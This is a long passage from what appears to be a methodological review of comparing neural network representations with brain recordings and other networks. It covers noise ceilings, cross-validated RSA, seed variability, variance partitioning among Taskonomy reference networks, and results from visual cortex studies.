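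Real differences between people have the opposite effect. RSA compares a single model RDM with every subject, so if two people's brains arrange the images differently, no model can match both, and the ceiling falls just as it does with noise. Encoding models, which use a network's activations to predict each voxel or electrode, are often fitted separately to each person, so they can capture individual differences that the usual estimates of the ceiling treat as noise. Maier and colleagues show that when people differ, both the leave-one-out estimate and the one that includes the subject settle below the true ceiling. In their simulations, the supposed upper bound was already too low with about eight subjects. They note that RSA does not have this bias, because it makes one prediction for everyone. A score of 60% of the ceiling in an RSA study is therefore not comparable with the same percentage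 in a study of encoding models.

The percentage also depends on how the researcher builds the RDMs. When Tan and Deng replaced their noise-corrected dissimilarity measure with one based on correlation, the best score fell from 51% of the lower bound to 29%, and a different network scored highest. They recomputed the ceiling for each version of the analysis, which is necessary because changing the measure or time window also changes how well subjects agree.

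### Scoring fitted models on held-out data

So far, the model's RDM has been fixed in advance, but researchers often fit something to the target first, such as the weights in a regression that combines several reference networks. The fitted model can pick up noise in the target, just as the mean RDM does in the upper bound. Tan and Deng used eight RDMs together to predict the group's RDM for EEG recorded before the scenes appeared, and still got an R² of 0.049. Eight predictors would reach only about 0.005 by chance if the 1,485 pairs of scenes were independent, but pairs that share a scene are not.

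The remedy is cross-validation, which means fitting the model to one part of the data and scoring it on another. In RSA, both the subjects and the images in the test have to be new, because the model can otherwise benefit from having fitted the subjects' noise or from weights that suit only those images. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore fit the model to some images in some subjects and test it on other images in other subjects. Dwivedi and colleagues scored their combinations of networks in the visual cortex this way.

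Splitting the images into test sets discards many of the pairs, because a pair counts toward the score only if both images are in the same set. With 500 images in five test sets of 100, only 24,750 of the 124,750 pairs count. Schütt and colleagues use two to five sets, depending on the number of images, and recommend repeating the analysis with different random splits, since the score can depend heavily on which images end up together. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), the preprint of their paper, notes that the ceiling has to be computed on the same test sets as the score.

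Held-out data can show that a fit has failed. Tan and Deng tried to improve the match by giving more weight to the network features that best reproduced the EEG RDM. They fitted the weights on half of the scenes. On the other half, the weights lowered the average correlation from 0.175 to 0.092 and made the match worse for 15 of the 16 descriptions.

Choosing the best layer of a network is also a form of fitting. Tan and Deng first chose each network's layer using all their participants. They then repeated the choice, leaving out one participant at a time, and got the same layer every time, so the choice had not inflated their scores for those participants.

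### When the target is a network

An artificial network usually gives exactly the same activations each time it receives the same image, unless it includes a deliberately random step. Its RDM therefore has no measurement noise. The appropriate ceiling depends on whether the researcher is studying one trained network or the procedure that produced it.

For one particular network, the highest possible score is 1. If a reference network has an R² of 0.42 with the target layer, the remaining 58% of the variance is real structure in that layer. A researcher can't attribute it to poor data, as a neuroscientist might.

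The main uncertainty comes from the choice of images, and the bootstrap can estimate it. For example, DINOv2 beat another network, CLIP ViT-B/32, consistently across Tan and Deng's participants (p = 0.008), but its lead was no longer significant when they resampled the scenes (p = 0.13). The two networks might well rank differently on images of other streets.

A claim about a recipe, such as "training this architecture to translate produces a layer like this", needs more than one network, because no candidate can be expected to predict the chance features of a single training run. The researcher can treat retrained copies of the network the way a neuroscientist treats subjects and apply the leave-one-out formula to them. The formula also works with units other than subjects, and *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* applies it to repeated recording sessions. The researcher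 should leave out whichever unit the claim is meant to generalize over.

### A worked example with four seeds

Suppose a researcher trains four copies of the target network with different seeds and computes the RDM of the same layer in each. For each copy, the researcher averages the other three RDMs and calculates how much of the variation in that copy's RDM the average explains. The four R² values are 0.70, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.70. Their mean, 0.70, is the lower bound. A candidate reference network has an average R² of 0.42 with the four copies, so it reaches 0.42/0.70 = 60% of the lower bound.

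The formulas given earlier also give a rough upper bound. If all pairs of copies are about equally similar, a lower bound of R² = 0.70 means that the RDMs of any two copies correlate at about 0.77. The true ceiling is then also an R² of about 0.77, and the upper bound is about 0.83. The candidate reaches 51% of the upper bound, so its true percentage is probably between 51% and 60%.

The researcher must calculate the candidate's score against each copy separately and then average the scores. If the researcher instead compared the candidate with the average RDM of the four copies, its R² would rise to about 0.51, because averaging removes much of the variation specific to each seed. Dividing that by 0.70 would give 73%, although the candidate had not changed.

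The candidate was trained from a single seed, which also limits its score. A fifth copy of the target, trained the same way, would have an average R² of only about 0.59 (0.77 squared) with the other four. That is below the lower bound, which uses the average of three copies and is therefore less affected by any one seed. The candidate reaches 71% of the fifth copy's score. Researchers can reduce the problem by training several copies of each reference network and averaging their RDMs, or they can correct for it. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) makes this correction for networks that predict how authentic people find an image. It estimates a network's reliability from the agreement between independently trained copies, then takes the square root of the product of human and network reliability as the highest correlation to expect. The same formula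 could be applied to RDMs.

Comparing a candidate with a fifth copy resembles a proposal in neuroscience. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes evaluating a brain model by whether its responses could be those of a typical animal of the species, using the same kind of mapping that relates one animal's responses to another's.

Four copies give only a rough estimate, and the four R² values are not independent, because every copy contributes to the averages used for the others. To generalize over both seeds and images, the researcher could bootstrap both together, but Schütt and colleagues show that doing this without a correction counts the noise three times and overestimates the uncertainty. They correct for this by resampling seeds and images separately, doubling the sum of the two variances, and subtracting the variance obtained by resampling both together.

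### Published ceilings between networks

Ceilings of this kind seem to be rare in published comparisons between networks. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest example. Xie and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same computer-generated images to estimate different things, such as an object's distance, rotation or category. They then compared the CKA between networks trained on different tasks with the CKA between networks trained on the same task from different seeds. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different tasks were often as similar as networks trained on the same task, but the late layers differed more. Xie and colleagues don't convert their scores into percentages of a ceiling, but the comparison serves the same purpose.

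In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the image similarities in each of 162 vision networks into 50 components and measured how consistently each component reappeared in the other networks. The highest score was 0.54, which they report as 64% of a "within-model stability ceiling" of 0.84. However, they obtained this ceiling by repeating the breakdown for the same trained network from different random starting points, without retraining it. Retraining would probably lower the ceiling because it would add another source of variation.

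For language models, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares the layers of BERT models that differ only in their random seed and plots the average distance between copies as a baseline. According to CKA, layer 7 in one copy is closer to layer 7 in another copy than to layers 4 or 10 in its own copy. This comparison is a useful check before naming a layer's function because it shows that differences between layers are larger than differences between seeds.

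### When only one copy exists

Retraining a large language model several times is usually too expensive. The simplest solution is to limit the claim to the one model that exists, using a ceiling of 1 and a bootstrap over inputs. Ranking the reference networks doesn't require a ceiling, since dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Judging how much remains unexplained does require one, as does comparing targets that vary by different amounts between seeds.

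To generalize from one large model to its training recipe, a researcher can use a smaller model of similar design that has been trained from several random seeds, as BERT has. The similarity between those versions is a rough guide to how high the score could be. This assumes that the choice of seed matters about as much in the large model, which may be wrong.

Another option is to retrain only the last part of the model several times from the same saved point. These copies share most of their history, so they will probably agree more than independent copies would. That would likely make the ceiling too high and a candidate's percentage of it too low. The reference networks are often much smaller than the target, so it may still be possible to train several copies of each with different seeds and measure how much the seed affects the ranking.

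### What a score at the ceiling leaves open

If the best model tested falls short of the ceiling, Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better one. If it reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they recommend better measurements, because noise may be hiding the model's remaining faults. The 2021 preprint *Statistical inference on representational geometries* says that a model at the ceiling "cannot be statistically rejected", which is weaker than saying it is correct.

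More than one model can be in that position. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks with the human inferior temporal cortex, using brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. After training on object recognition and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted the cortex equally well on new images and new people. Fitting raised the explained variance by 124% and may have removed some differences between the networks.

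All nine networks had the same task, so their equal scores don't show that networks with different tasks would score the same. The results of Xie and colleagues are a bigger problem for inferring a network's function from its score. On a benchmark of how well networks predict responses in the primate visual cortex, a network trained only to estimate an object's distance scored 0.399, while one trained on all their tasks together scored 0.411. In many of their networks' early and middle layers, copies trained on the target's own task scored no higher than a network trained on something else. When that happens, reaching the ceiling doesn't identify the task.

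Two models can also have similar scores while matching different parts of the target. In the Berlin data, a simple description of the edges in each scene reached 36% of the lower bound, about as much as most of the trained networks. Its RDM correlated at only 0.13 with DINOv2's, and the two together reached 57%, compared with 51% for DINOv2 alone.

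## How is one task's contribution separated from another's?

Reference networks trained on related tasks resemble one another, so several may match a target layer for the same reason. Suppose a scene classifier and an object classifier both score well. The layer might serve both tasks, or it might serve only one, with the other network scoring well because its RDM is similar to the first network's. Their separate scores look the same in both cases. *Variance partitioning* measures how much each network adds to what the others explain.

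### The regression

The researcher writes the triangle of each RDM as a column with one row per pair of images, then predicts the target's column from the candidates' columns:

target = b₀ + b₁ × scene + b₂ × object + error

The weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ minimize the sum of the squared errors. R² is 1 minus the ratio of that sum to the sum of the squared deviations of the target's entries from their mean. With a single candidate, R² is the square of Pearson's correlation between the candidate and target RDMs. To use Spearman's correlation instead, a researcher can first replace each column with its ranks.

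Squaring a correlation removes its sign, which can be misleading. In the four-photograph example, the edge network's RDM had a Pearson correlation of −0.57 with the target's, so its R² is 0.33, even though the edge network tends to separate the photographs that the target layer groups together. The regression reaches this R² by giving the edge network a negative weight. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (Thorat, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with *non-negative regression*, which allows only weights of zero or more. The edge network's R² then falls to 0.

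One network can contribute several RDMs. Dwivedi and colleagues used the last two layers of each encoder, so their regressions on three networks had six predictors. They report adjusted R², which subtracts a little for each predictor. With their 50 images and six predictors, the adjustment lowers an R² of 0.350 to 0.347. This reduction is probably too small, because the formula treats the 1,225 image pairs as independent.

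### Two candidates

For two candidates, A and B, the researcher runs three regressions: one on A, one on B and one on both. The parts are

unique to A = R²(A, B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A, B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B)

Suppose the scene network alone has an R² of 0.30, the object network alone has 0.25, and the two together have 0.35. The scene network's unique variance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, the object network's is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, and their shared variance is 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.20. The object network also explains two thirds of the variance that the scene network explains, and the regression can't show which task is responsible for that shared part.

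A candidate that scores well alone can have no unique variance, depending on what else is in the regression. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (Vaidya, Jain and Huth, 2022) used the layers of HuBERT, a network trained on unlabeled speech, and simpler descriptions of the sound to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. (It predicted the responses directly instead of comparing RDMs, but unique variance is calculated the same way.) One of the simpler descriptions, of how the mouth forms each speech sound, explained variance that HuBERT's first layer did not, but the ninth layer explained all or nearly all of the variance that this description did.

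### Three candidates

Three candidates require seven regressions. Here are invented results for three groups of tasks:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.25 |
| 3D | 0.21 |
| 2D | 0.15 |
| Semantic and 3D | 0.30 |
| Semantic and 2D | 0.29 |
| 3D and 2D | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.32 |

For candidates A, B and C, the formulas are

unique to A = R²(A, B, C) − R²(B, C)

shared by A and B only = R²(A, C) + R²(B, C) − R²(C) − R²(A, B, C)

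common to all three = R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A, B) − R²(A, C) − R²(B, C) + R²(A, B, C)

The unique variance is 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08 for the semantic RDM, 0.03 for the 3D RDM and 0.02 for the 2D RDM. All three RDMs share 0.10. Beyond that, the semantic and 3D RDMs share 0.06, the semantic and 2D RDMs share 0.01, and the 3D and 2D RDMs share 0.02. The seven parts add up to 0.32.

The largest part of the explained variance in this example does not show which task the layer serves. The semantic RDM is the best candidate, but only a quarter of the explained variance is unique to it.

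### Is a small unique part meaningful?

Adding a predictor can't lower R² on the data used for the fit, so even an irrelevant RDM will usually have some unique variance. Dwivedi and colleagues tested their unique variance values by shuffling the images 10,000 times and recomputing them. Scoring the regressions on held-out images also helps, because an irrelevant predictor tends to lower R² there. Its unique variance can then be slightly negative, which the researcher should read as zero.

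Dwivedi and colleagues computed their error bars by repeatedly drawing 45 of the 50 images without replacement and taking the standard deviation of the results. Any two such samples share at least 40 images, so the results vary less than they would with new images. For a simple average, this standard deviation must be multiplied by 3 to give the usual standard error, and a similar correction should apply here. Differences between candidates in their charts are therefore less certain than the error bars suggest.

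Two networks can also each explain real unique variance when both were trained on the same task. Suppose two copies of one reference network, trained from different seeds, have RDMs that correlate at 0.77. If each has an R² of 0.42 with the target, the two together have an R² of 0.47, so each has a unique variance of 0.05. Each copy only approximates what the task produces, so the two together predict the target better than either does alone. It is therefore worth training a second copy of the leading candidate for comparison. If a network trained on a different task adds no more than the second copy does, its unique variance is poor evidence for a second function.

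### Why not partition all 18 networks?

Variance partitioning with n candidates requires 2ⁿ − 1 regressions, which is 262,143 for the 18 task-trained networks that Dwivedi and colleagues used. It would split the variance into as many parts, about 214 for each pair of images in their data. They call this impractical, and Vaidya and colleagues used only two candidates at a time because partitioning "quickly becomes intractable" with more.

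Most of the computation is for the variance that networks share. Calculating the unique variance of all 18 networks takes only 19 regressions: one with every network and 18 that each leave one out. But the results would be of little use, because some combination of the other 17 networks explains almost anything that one network explains. Each network's unique variance could be close to zero even if the networks together explained the target well.

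Dwivedi and colleagues reduced the number of candidates in two ways. In one analysis, they kept the three networks with the highest R² for each brain region. In the other, they averaged the RDMs within each group of tasks (2D, 3D and semantic), which left three RDMs. The two approaches have different problems.

**Keeping the best three** favors networks whose scores were raised by chance, through the choice of images or noise in the recordings. Suppose 18 networks all have a true R² of 0.10, and chance shifts each score independently by about 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.14 on average, and the best three will average about 0.13. Scores based on the same images tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the networks on the same subject-averaged RDMs whose variance they then partitioned. It is safer to choose the three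 networks using some images and subjects and partition the variance using others.

The best three networks may also all come from one group, and the partition then doesn't measure the other groups' contributions. This happened in V3b, a region of the dorsal visual cortex, where all three were 3D networks. The semantic contribution appeared only in the analysis of group averages.

Averaging the RDMs of a group of networks can hide one that matches the target well. Suppose six networks have RDMs that correlate with each other at 0.5. One correlates with the target at 0.5 and the other five at 0.1. The first has an R² of 0.25, but the average of the six has an R² of only 0.05 (if the six RDMs have equal variance). Dwivedi and colleagues think something like this explains why the 3D average had no significant unique variance in the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes,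 although a 3D network was among the three best for that region.

Averaging can also favor large groups. If every network correlates with the target at 0.3 and with the others in its group at 0.5, averaging six networks gives an R² of 0.15 and averaging three gives 0.135. The larger group scores higher because averaging more networks removes more of what is peculiar to each one.

A third option is to treat each group as a block. The researcher gives each RDM its own weight in the regression, but adds or removes all the RDMs in a group together. Three groups still need only seven regressions, and a strong member can have a large weight. But a block with more RDMs has more weights to fit, so held-out scoring is essential. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with a similar imbalance in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, where they compared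 a large language model's representation with smaller ones as predictors of brain activity. Before each comparison, they compressed the language model's representation to the size of the smaller one.

### How similar candidates shrink each other's unique variance

The more similar two candidates are, the less either adds to the other. In the table, the separate R² values of the scene and object networks stay at 0.30 and 0.25, and only the correlation between their RDMs changes.

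| Correlation between the candidates | R² together | Unique to scene | Unique to object | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Both networks match the target at least as well in the last row as in the first. A small unique variance can therefore mean either that a candidate matches the target poorly or that the regression includes another candidate similar to it.

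When two of three candidate networks are related, the third can have the largest unique variance just because no other network in the regression is similar to it. Dwivedi and colleagues found this pattern in the region PHC2, where two semantic networks each had less unique variance than one 3D network, and they declined to conclude that the 3D network was better.

One remedy is to calculate how much variance the related candidates explain as a group, beyond what the other candidates explain. In the three-candidate example, the semantic and 3D RDMs uniquely explain 0.08 and 0.03 of the variance, but removing both lowers R² from 0.32 to 0.15, a loss of 0.17. The extra 0.06 is explained variance that only those two share. The researcher can then say that the layer is related to recognizing objects or surfaces, rather than flat image properties, without choosing between objects and surfaces.

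### Negative shared variance

Shared variance can be negative, although people often draw it as the overlap between two circles. Suppose candidate A alone has an R² of 0.10, candidate B alone has 0.00, and the two together have 0.15. A's unique variance is then 0.15, which is larger than its R² alone, and B's is 0.05. The shared variance is 0.10 + 0.00 − 0.15 = −0.05.

Statisticians call this *suppression*. Suppose A is the RDM of a scene network and depends partly on brightness, B is an RDM of brightness alone, and the target layer ignores brightness. B can't predict the target by itself, but subtracting some of B from A removes variation unrelated to the target, so the result predicts the target better than A does. With all three RDMs on a common scale, the best prediction here is about 0.47 × A − 0.27 × B. B's unique variance of 0.05 comes from this correction to A, so it isn't evidence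 that the layer represents brightness.

Non-negative regression prevents this case. B's weight can't fall below zero, so B drops out, R² stays at 0.10, and all of it is unique to A. However, suppression can still happen when both weights are positive. For example, if two RDMs each correlate with the target at 0.30 but with each other at −0.30, each has an R² of 0.09 alone and the two together have 0.26, so the shared variance is −0.08.

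Thorat and colleagues warn that their unique variances are probably too high for this reason, even though they used non-negative regression. Their best network learned to predict what the eye would see where it looked next. They partitioned variance in the ventral visual cortex between this network and many others, one at a time. Among the others, EfficientNet, an image classifier, had the largest unique variance, at 0.019, and the glimpse-predicting network accounted for 90% of what EfficientNet explained. Correcting for suppression would make the other networks' contributions even smaller, so suppression doesn't threaten the conclusion that they add little. It would, however, seriously undermine a claim that a candidate with a unique variance of 0.02 reveals a second function.

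A negative shared part is easy to notice with two candidates. Suppression can be harder to notice when it occurs together with ordinary overlap, because the shared part is the net result of both and may still be positive. A researcher can check whether any weight is negative and whether any candidate's unique variance exceeds the R² it achieves by itself. Neither should happen if the candidates simply overlap.

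### When the real task is missing

Variance partitioning can only divide variance among the candidate tasks in the regression. If the layer's real task is missing, related tasks may appear to explain the layer instead.

Suppose a target layer estimates distance, and the RDM of a distance-estimating network would predict the layer's RDM with an R² of 0.60. The researcher doesn't have that network but has two related ones, one that estimates surface normals and one that estimates occlusion edges. Each one's RDM correlates at 0.71 with the missing network's RDM and matches the target only because of that resemblance, so each alone has an R² of 0.30. If the two RDMs correlate at 0.50 with each other, their combined R² is 0.40. Each network then has a unique variance of 0.10, and the remaining 0.20 is shared.

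The layer has neither network's function, although the results suggest that it has both. If the researcher added the distance-estimating network, R² would rise to 0.60 and both unique variances would fall to zero. Two networks can therefore each explain substantial unique variance when the layer has a single function that both partly capture. This makes Dwivedi and colleagues' caveat about missing tasks important, because they otherwise take joint prediction by several networks as a sign that a region has several roles. Deciding between the two explanations would take a network for the missing task, because more images would only make the estimates more precise.

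A combined R² well below the noise ceiling is a reason to suspect that a task is missing, but the gap could also come from differences in architecture or training.

### Removing one candidate from another

Orthogonalization is another way to separate two candidates. The researcher predicts candidate B's RDM from candidate A's and keeps only the errors, which are the part of B's RDM that has no linear relationship with A's. The researcher then measures how much of the target's variance these errors explain.

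In an ordinary regression fitted and scored on the same data, the remainder's R² is exactly B's unique variance. For the scene and object networks, the object network's remainder explains 0.05, as before. Comparing that 0.05 with the scene network's full 0.30 is misleading because the 0.30 includes all the shared variance. If the researcher starts with the object network instead, it explains 0.25 and the scene network's remainder explains 0.10, so whichever network comes first appears to dominate. A fair comparison uses the two remainders, 0.10 and 0.05, and reports the shared 0.20 separately.

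Subtracting R² values and orthogonalization can give different results when researchers penalize large weights or score the regression on held-out data. Xu and colleagues partitioned variance by subtracting R² values, repeated the analysis with orthogonalization, and got qualitatively similar results. Non-negative regression changes which combinations of the candidates the researcher accepts as a match. It is the better choice when a negative weight would make no sense as evidence for a task.

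### Controlling for the raw inputs

Two networks can also have similar RDMs because they received the same images. Two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations in almost any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with the first layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and 20 small images. They made two random networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained one. The CKA between the two random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images.

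The correction starts with a table of similarities between the raw images. For each network, it subtracts the multiple of this table that best fits the network's own similarity table, then compares what remains. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72, reversing their original order.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps to recognize trained networks as alike. They compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and counted how many of the 50 similarity scores were clearly higher than those between random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 scores were clearly higher with corrected CKA, compared with either none or 14 with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. For RSA, the correction made a large difference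 in the first two blocks and almost none after that. In the last two blocks, none of the scores were clearly higher with any measure. They suggest that the networks have learned different things by then because their training images belong to different classes.

The correction assumes that similarities in the input have an additive effect, which becomes less plausible in deeper layers. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's worked better in deep blocks, but it discards what earlier layers have computed. The benefit also varied widely. When Cui and colleagues trained a language model further on different languages, the similarity of the languages correlated with that of the models at −0.36 under ordinary CKA and 0.92 under the corrected version. But when they used CKA to predict how networks would differ in accuracy on distorted images, the correction raised the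 correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

To apply the same control in variance partitioning, a researcher adds an RDM of the raw images as another predictor. Suppose this RDM alone gives an R² of 0.20 and adding the scene network's RDM raises R² to 0.35. The scene network then explains an additional 0.15 of the variance. Removing the inputs from both RDMs, as Cui and colleagues do, gives a similar quantity on a different scale. On that scale, the scene network explains 0.15 of the 0.80 that the inputs leave unexplained, or 19%. A researcher should say which figure they are reporting.

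### Controlling for the architecture

The regression should also include an untrained network's RDM, because the raw images don't capture the effects of the architecture. Dwivedi and colleagues left their untrained network out of their partitions, so their unique variances measure what each network explains beyond the other trained networks, not what training added.

With both controls, an invented result might look like this:

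| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Raw images and untrained network | 0.18 |
| Scene network | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.34 |

The scene network has an R² of 0.30, of which 0.16 is variance that the two controls don't explain. The images and the untrained architecture can account for the other 0.14. If an edge network has an R² of 0.28 but adds only 0.05 to the controls, the two networks differ by 0.11 in what they add, although their total scores differ by only 0.02.

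The comparison depends on how the untrained network is made. Cui and colleagues made some random networks by adding large random noise to the trained weights and others by shuffling the weights within each layer. In the third block, ordinary CKA identified all the trained networks when the random networks had shuffled weights, but none when they had added noise. For matching a layer to a task, the most direct control is a network with the same architecture as the reference networks and the random weights that training would start from, preferably averaged over several seeds.

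Both controls can remove variance that a candidate should get credit for. Edge detection depends closely on the pixels, so an edge network's RDM will probably resemble that of the raw images more than a scene network's does. If the target layer detects edges, much of the evidence for this will be in the variance that the edge network shares with the controls, and the edge network's unique variance will be small. The controls therefore penalize candidates for early layers more than candidates for late ones. Reporting each candidate's R² with and without the controls shows how much of its score is ambiguous in this way.

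## What did the method find in the visual cortex?

Dwivedi and colleagues combined reference networks, noise ceilings and variance partitioning in one study of the human visual cortex. Brain regions are a good test of the method because neuroscientists already had evidence from other experiments about what many of them do. Researchers rarely have such evidence for a layer of an artificial network.

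Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, a region at the back of the head, and then pass to V2 and V3. Beyond these early regions, neuroscientists traditionally distinguish two pathways. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain and helps recognize what things are. The dorsal stream runs toward the top of the head and helps locate things and guide movement.

### The scans and the networks

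The brain data came from an earlier experiment in which 16 people viewed photographs in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. Each photograph appeared for 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button to report whether it showed a bathroom. Dwivedi and colleagues analyzed the responses to 50 indoor scenes, none of them bathrooms.

They compared these responses with 18 Taskonomy networks and an untrained network with the same encoder. They left out the geometric tasks, such as finding vanishing points, because these did not form a consistent cluster. From each network they took the last two encoder layers, whose representations had been the most task-specific in their tests. They used the RDMs of these two layers to predict a brain region's RDM, averaged over the 16 people, and ranked the networks by R².

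They did this first for a small cube of voxels around every point in the visual cortex, which gives a map without fixed boundaries, and then for 25 regions from a standard atlas. They kept 15 of these regions and excluded the rest as too noisy.

### Which tasks matched which regions

On the map, 2D networks tended to be the best match for early regions, 3D networks for dorsal regions, and semantic networks for ventral regions and some dorsal ones. But the map colors each point by the network with the highest R², even if its lead is small. Variance partitioning in the 15 regions is a stricter test. The table gives the results for the best three networks in each region and for the averages of the three groups. The letters v and d mark the ventral and dorsal parts of a region.

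| Regions | Among the best three networks | Groups with notable unique variance |
|---|---|---|
| V1v, V1d, V2v, V3v, hV4 | Edge detection leads | 2D |
| V2d | Edge detection leads | 2D, 3D and semantic |
| VO1, VO2 (ventral) | Semantic segmentation leads | Semantic |
| PHC1, PHC2 (ventral) | Mixture of 3D and semantic | Semantic |
| V3d (dorsal) | All 3D | 3D |
| V3a (dorsal) | Mixture of 3D and semantic | 3D |
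| V3b (dorsal) | All 3D | 3D and semantic |
| LO1, LO2 (side of the brain) | Mixture of 3D and semantic | 3D and semantic |

The two analyses show the same broad pattern but differ in some regions. In V2d, for example, the edge network ranks clearly first among the best three, but all three group averages explain significant unique variance.

Dwivedi and colleagues also examined two regions that respond strongly to scenes. In the occipital place area (OPA), the three best networks were all 3D. In the parahippocampal place area (PPA), two were semantic and one was 3D.

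Much of this agrees with earlier neuroscience, but some matches suggested new hypotheses. For example, a network that finds 3D keypoints (locally important points near object boundaries and on stable surfaces) explained significant unique variance in nine regions, including the OPA and PPA. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that these regions may pick out parts of a scene that deserve attention, for instance when someone is searching for an object, and they present this as an idea to test in new experiments.

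### How can a tiny R² be 60% of the ceiling?

Together, the best three networks reached more than 60% of the lower bound of the noise ceiling in nine of the 15 regions. Yet their R² values on held-out data were low, ranging from 0.014 in PHC2 to 0.27 in V1v. The median across regions was 0.044, in VO1.

Both results can be true because these R² values measure how well the networks predict a single person's RDM, which is mostly noise when it comes from a brain scan. Dwivedi and colleagues fitted the regression to the average RDM of 15 people for half of the images, then tested it on the sixteenth person's RDM for the other half. Even the average of the other 15 people's RDMs explained little of the variation in the sixteenth's.

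VO1 shows how much noise can lower R². It is one of the nine regions where R² is more than 60% of the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Its R² is 0.044, so its lower bound must be below 0.073. (Dwivedi and colleagues kept only regions with a lower noise ceiling above 0.1. VO1 would have been excluded if that threshold were an R², so the threshold is probably on another scale, such as correlation.) If the lower bound is 0.073, and we make the idealized assumption that people share one true RDM and differ only by noise, then two people's RDMs correlate at about 0.11. A model that matched the true RDM exactly would have an R² of about 0.11 with one person's RDM but 0.67 with the average of all 16, because averaging removes most of the noise. The R² of the three networks would likewise rise from 0.044 to about 0.26.

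The same match is therefore 4% of one person's variance, 26% of the group average's, 39% of what the true model would explain and 60% of the lower bound. The last figure supports the claim that the networks capture a good part of what can be measured in VO1, but it doesn't mean they explain 60% of what VO1 does, even for these 50 scenes.

The published percentages may also be somewhat too low, because the networks had to predict new images while the ceiling calculation didn't use held-out images. But Dwivedi and colleagues appear to have chosen the best three networks using all the people and images, so the test data influenced the choice and may have made the percentages somewhat too high.

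### Can the differences only come from the task?

Like Dwivedi and Roig before them, Dwivedi and colleagues argue that differences between the networks "cannot be attributed to the training data statistics, architecture, or learning algorithm". Their comparison is much better controlled than those in studies that use whatever networks are available, and it rules out several alternative explanations, but not all.

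Each task had only one training run, so some differences could come from the random seed. This matters more for individual networks than for groups. The seed could easily change whether edge detection or denoising ranks first in V1, but it is unlikely to explain why most of the 2D networks lean toward early regions and most of the 3D networks toward dorsal ones.

The same encoder may also suit some tasks better than others. Cadena and colleagues, whose study of monkeys is described below, raise this possibility for semantic segmentation. The decoder for this task receives only the encoder's final output, so this output must retain both the objects' categories and the exact positions of their boundaries. Other designs pass details from early layers directly to the decoder, which would let the end of the encoder represent categories more abstractly. The match between semantic segmentation and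 VO1 could therefore depend partly on how the Taskonomy networks divide the work between encoder and decoder.

The choice of layers matters too, especially for the early regions. A scene classifier probably detects edges in its early layers, as an edge detector does, but Dwivedi and colleagues compared only the ends of the encoders. By then, the scene classifier may have discarded much of the detail that the edge detector has to keep. The edge detector could then match V1 best even if V1 provides information for every visual task. Studies that searched all the layers, described below, support this explanation.

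Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single set of scenes, so their results describe what each region does when people look at scenes, not at faces, bodies or isolated objects. Participants were also searching for bathrooms, which could have made their brain responses more semantic than usual.

*Visual features are processed before navigational affordances in the human brain* (Dwivedi, Sadiya and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on that last point, using EEG and the same kind of images. Its 16 new participants viewed 50 indoor scenes and had to imagine the paths they could take through each room. The study compared their EEG recordings with the same 18 networks, in steps of 10 milliseconds. The semantic networks still explained much more unique variance (0.039 at most) than the 3D networks (0.006), although planning a path seems to favor 3D information. Unique variance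 peaked 128 milliseconds after the image appeared for the 2D networks and at 162 milliseconds for the semantic networks, which fits a progression from early to later regions. The 3D networks peaked at 172 milliseconds, but that timing was too uncertain to distinguish from either of the others.

### Predicting voxels instead of comparing RDMs

In *Neural Taskonomy*, Wang, Tarr and Wehbe (2019) had already compared Taskonomy networks with the human brain using a different method and many more images. Three people viewed 4,916 photographs of indoor and outdoor objects and scenes and rated how much they liked them. Wang and colleagues took the final encoder output of 21 networks and fitted a regression for each voxel to predict its response from the network's activations. They then correlated the predicted and actual responses to new photographs.

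3D networks predicted responses far better than 2D networks did in the OPA, the PPA and two other regions involved in seeing scenes and objects, which agrees with the 2021 map. In early visual regions, the two kinds did about equally well, whereas Dwivedi and colleagues found that 2D networks did clearly better. The networks that classify objects and scenes were best in every region, including the OPA, where Dwivedi and colleagues' best three were all 3D.

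The methods could explain some of this. A regression, like a linear probe, can succeed if the right information is anywhere in a network's output, whereas RSA depends on the overall arrangement of the images. The choice of photographs may also matter, because a set of rooms varies less in category than a set that includes animals, streets and kitchens, so a larger share of its variation comes from geometry.

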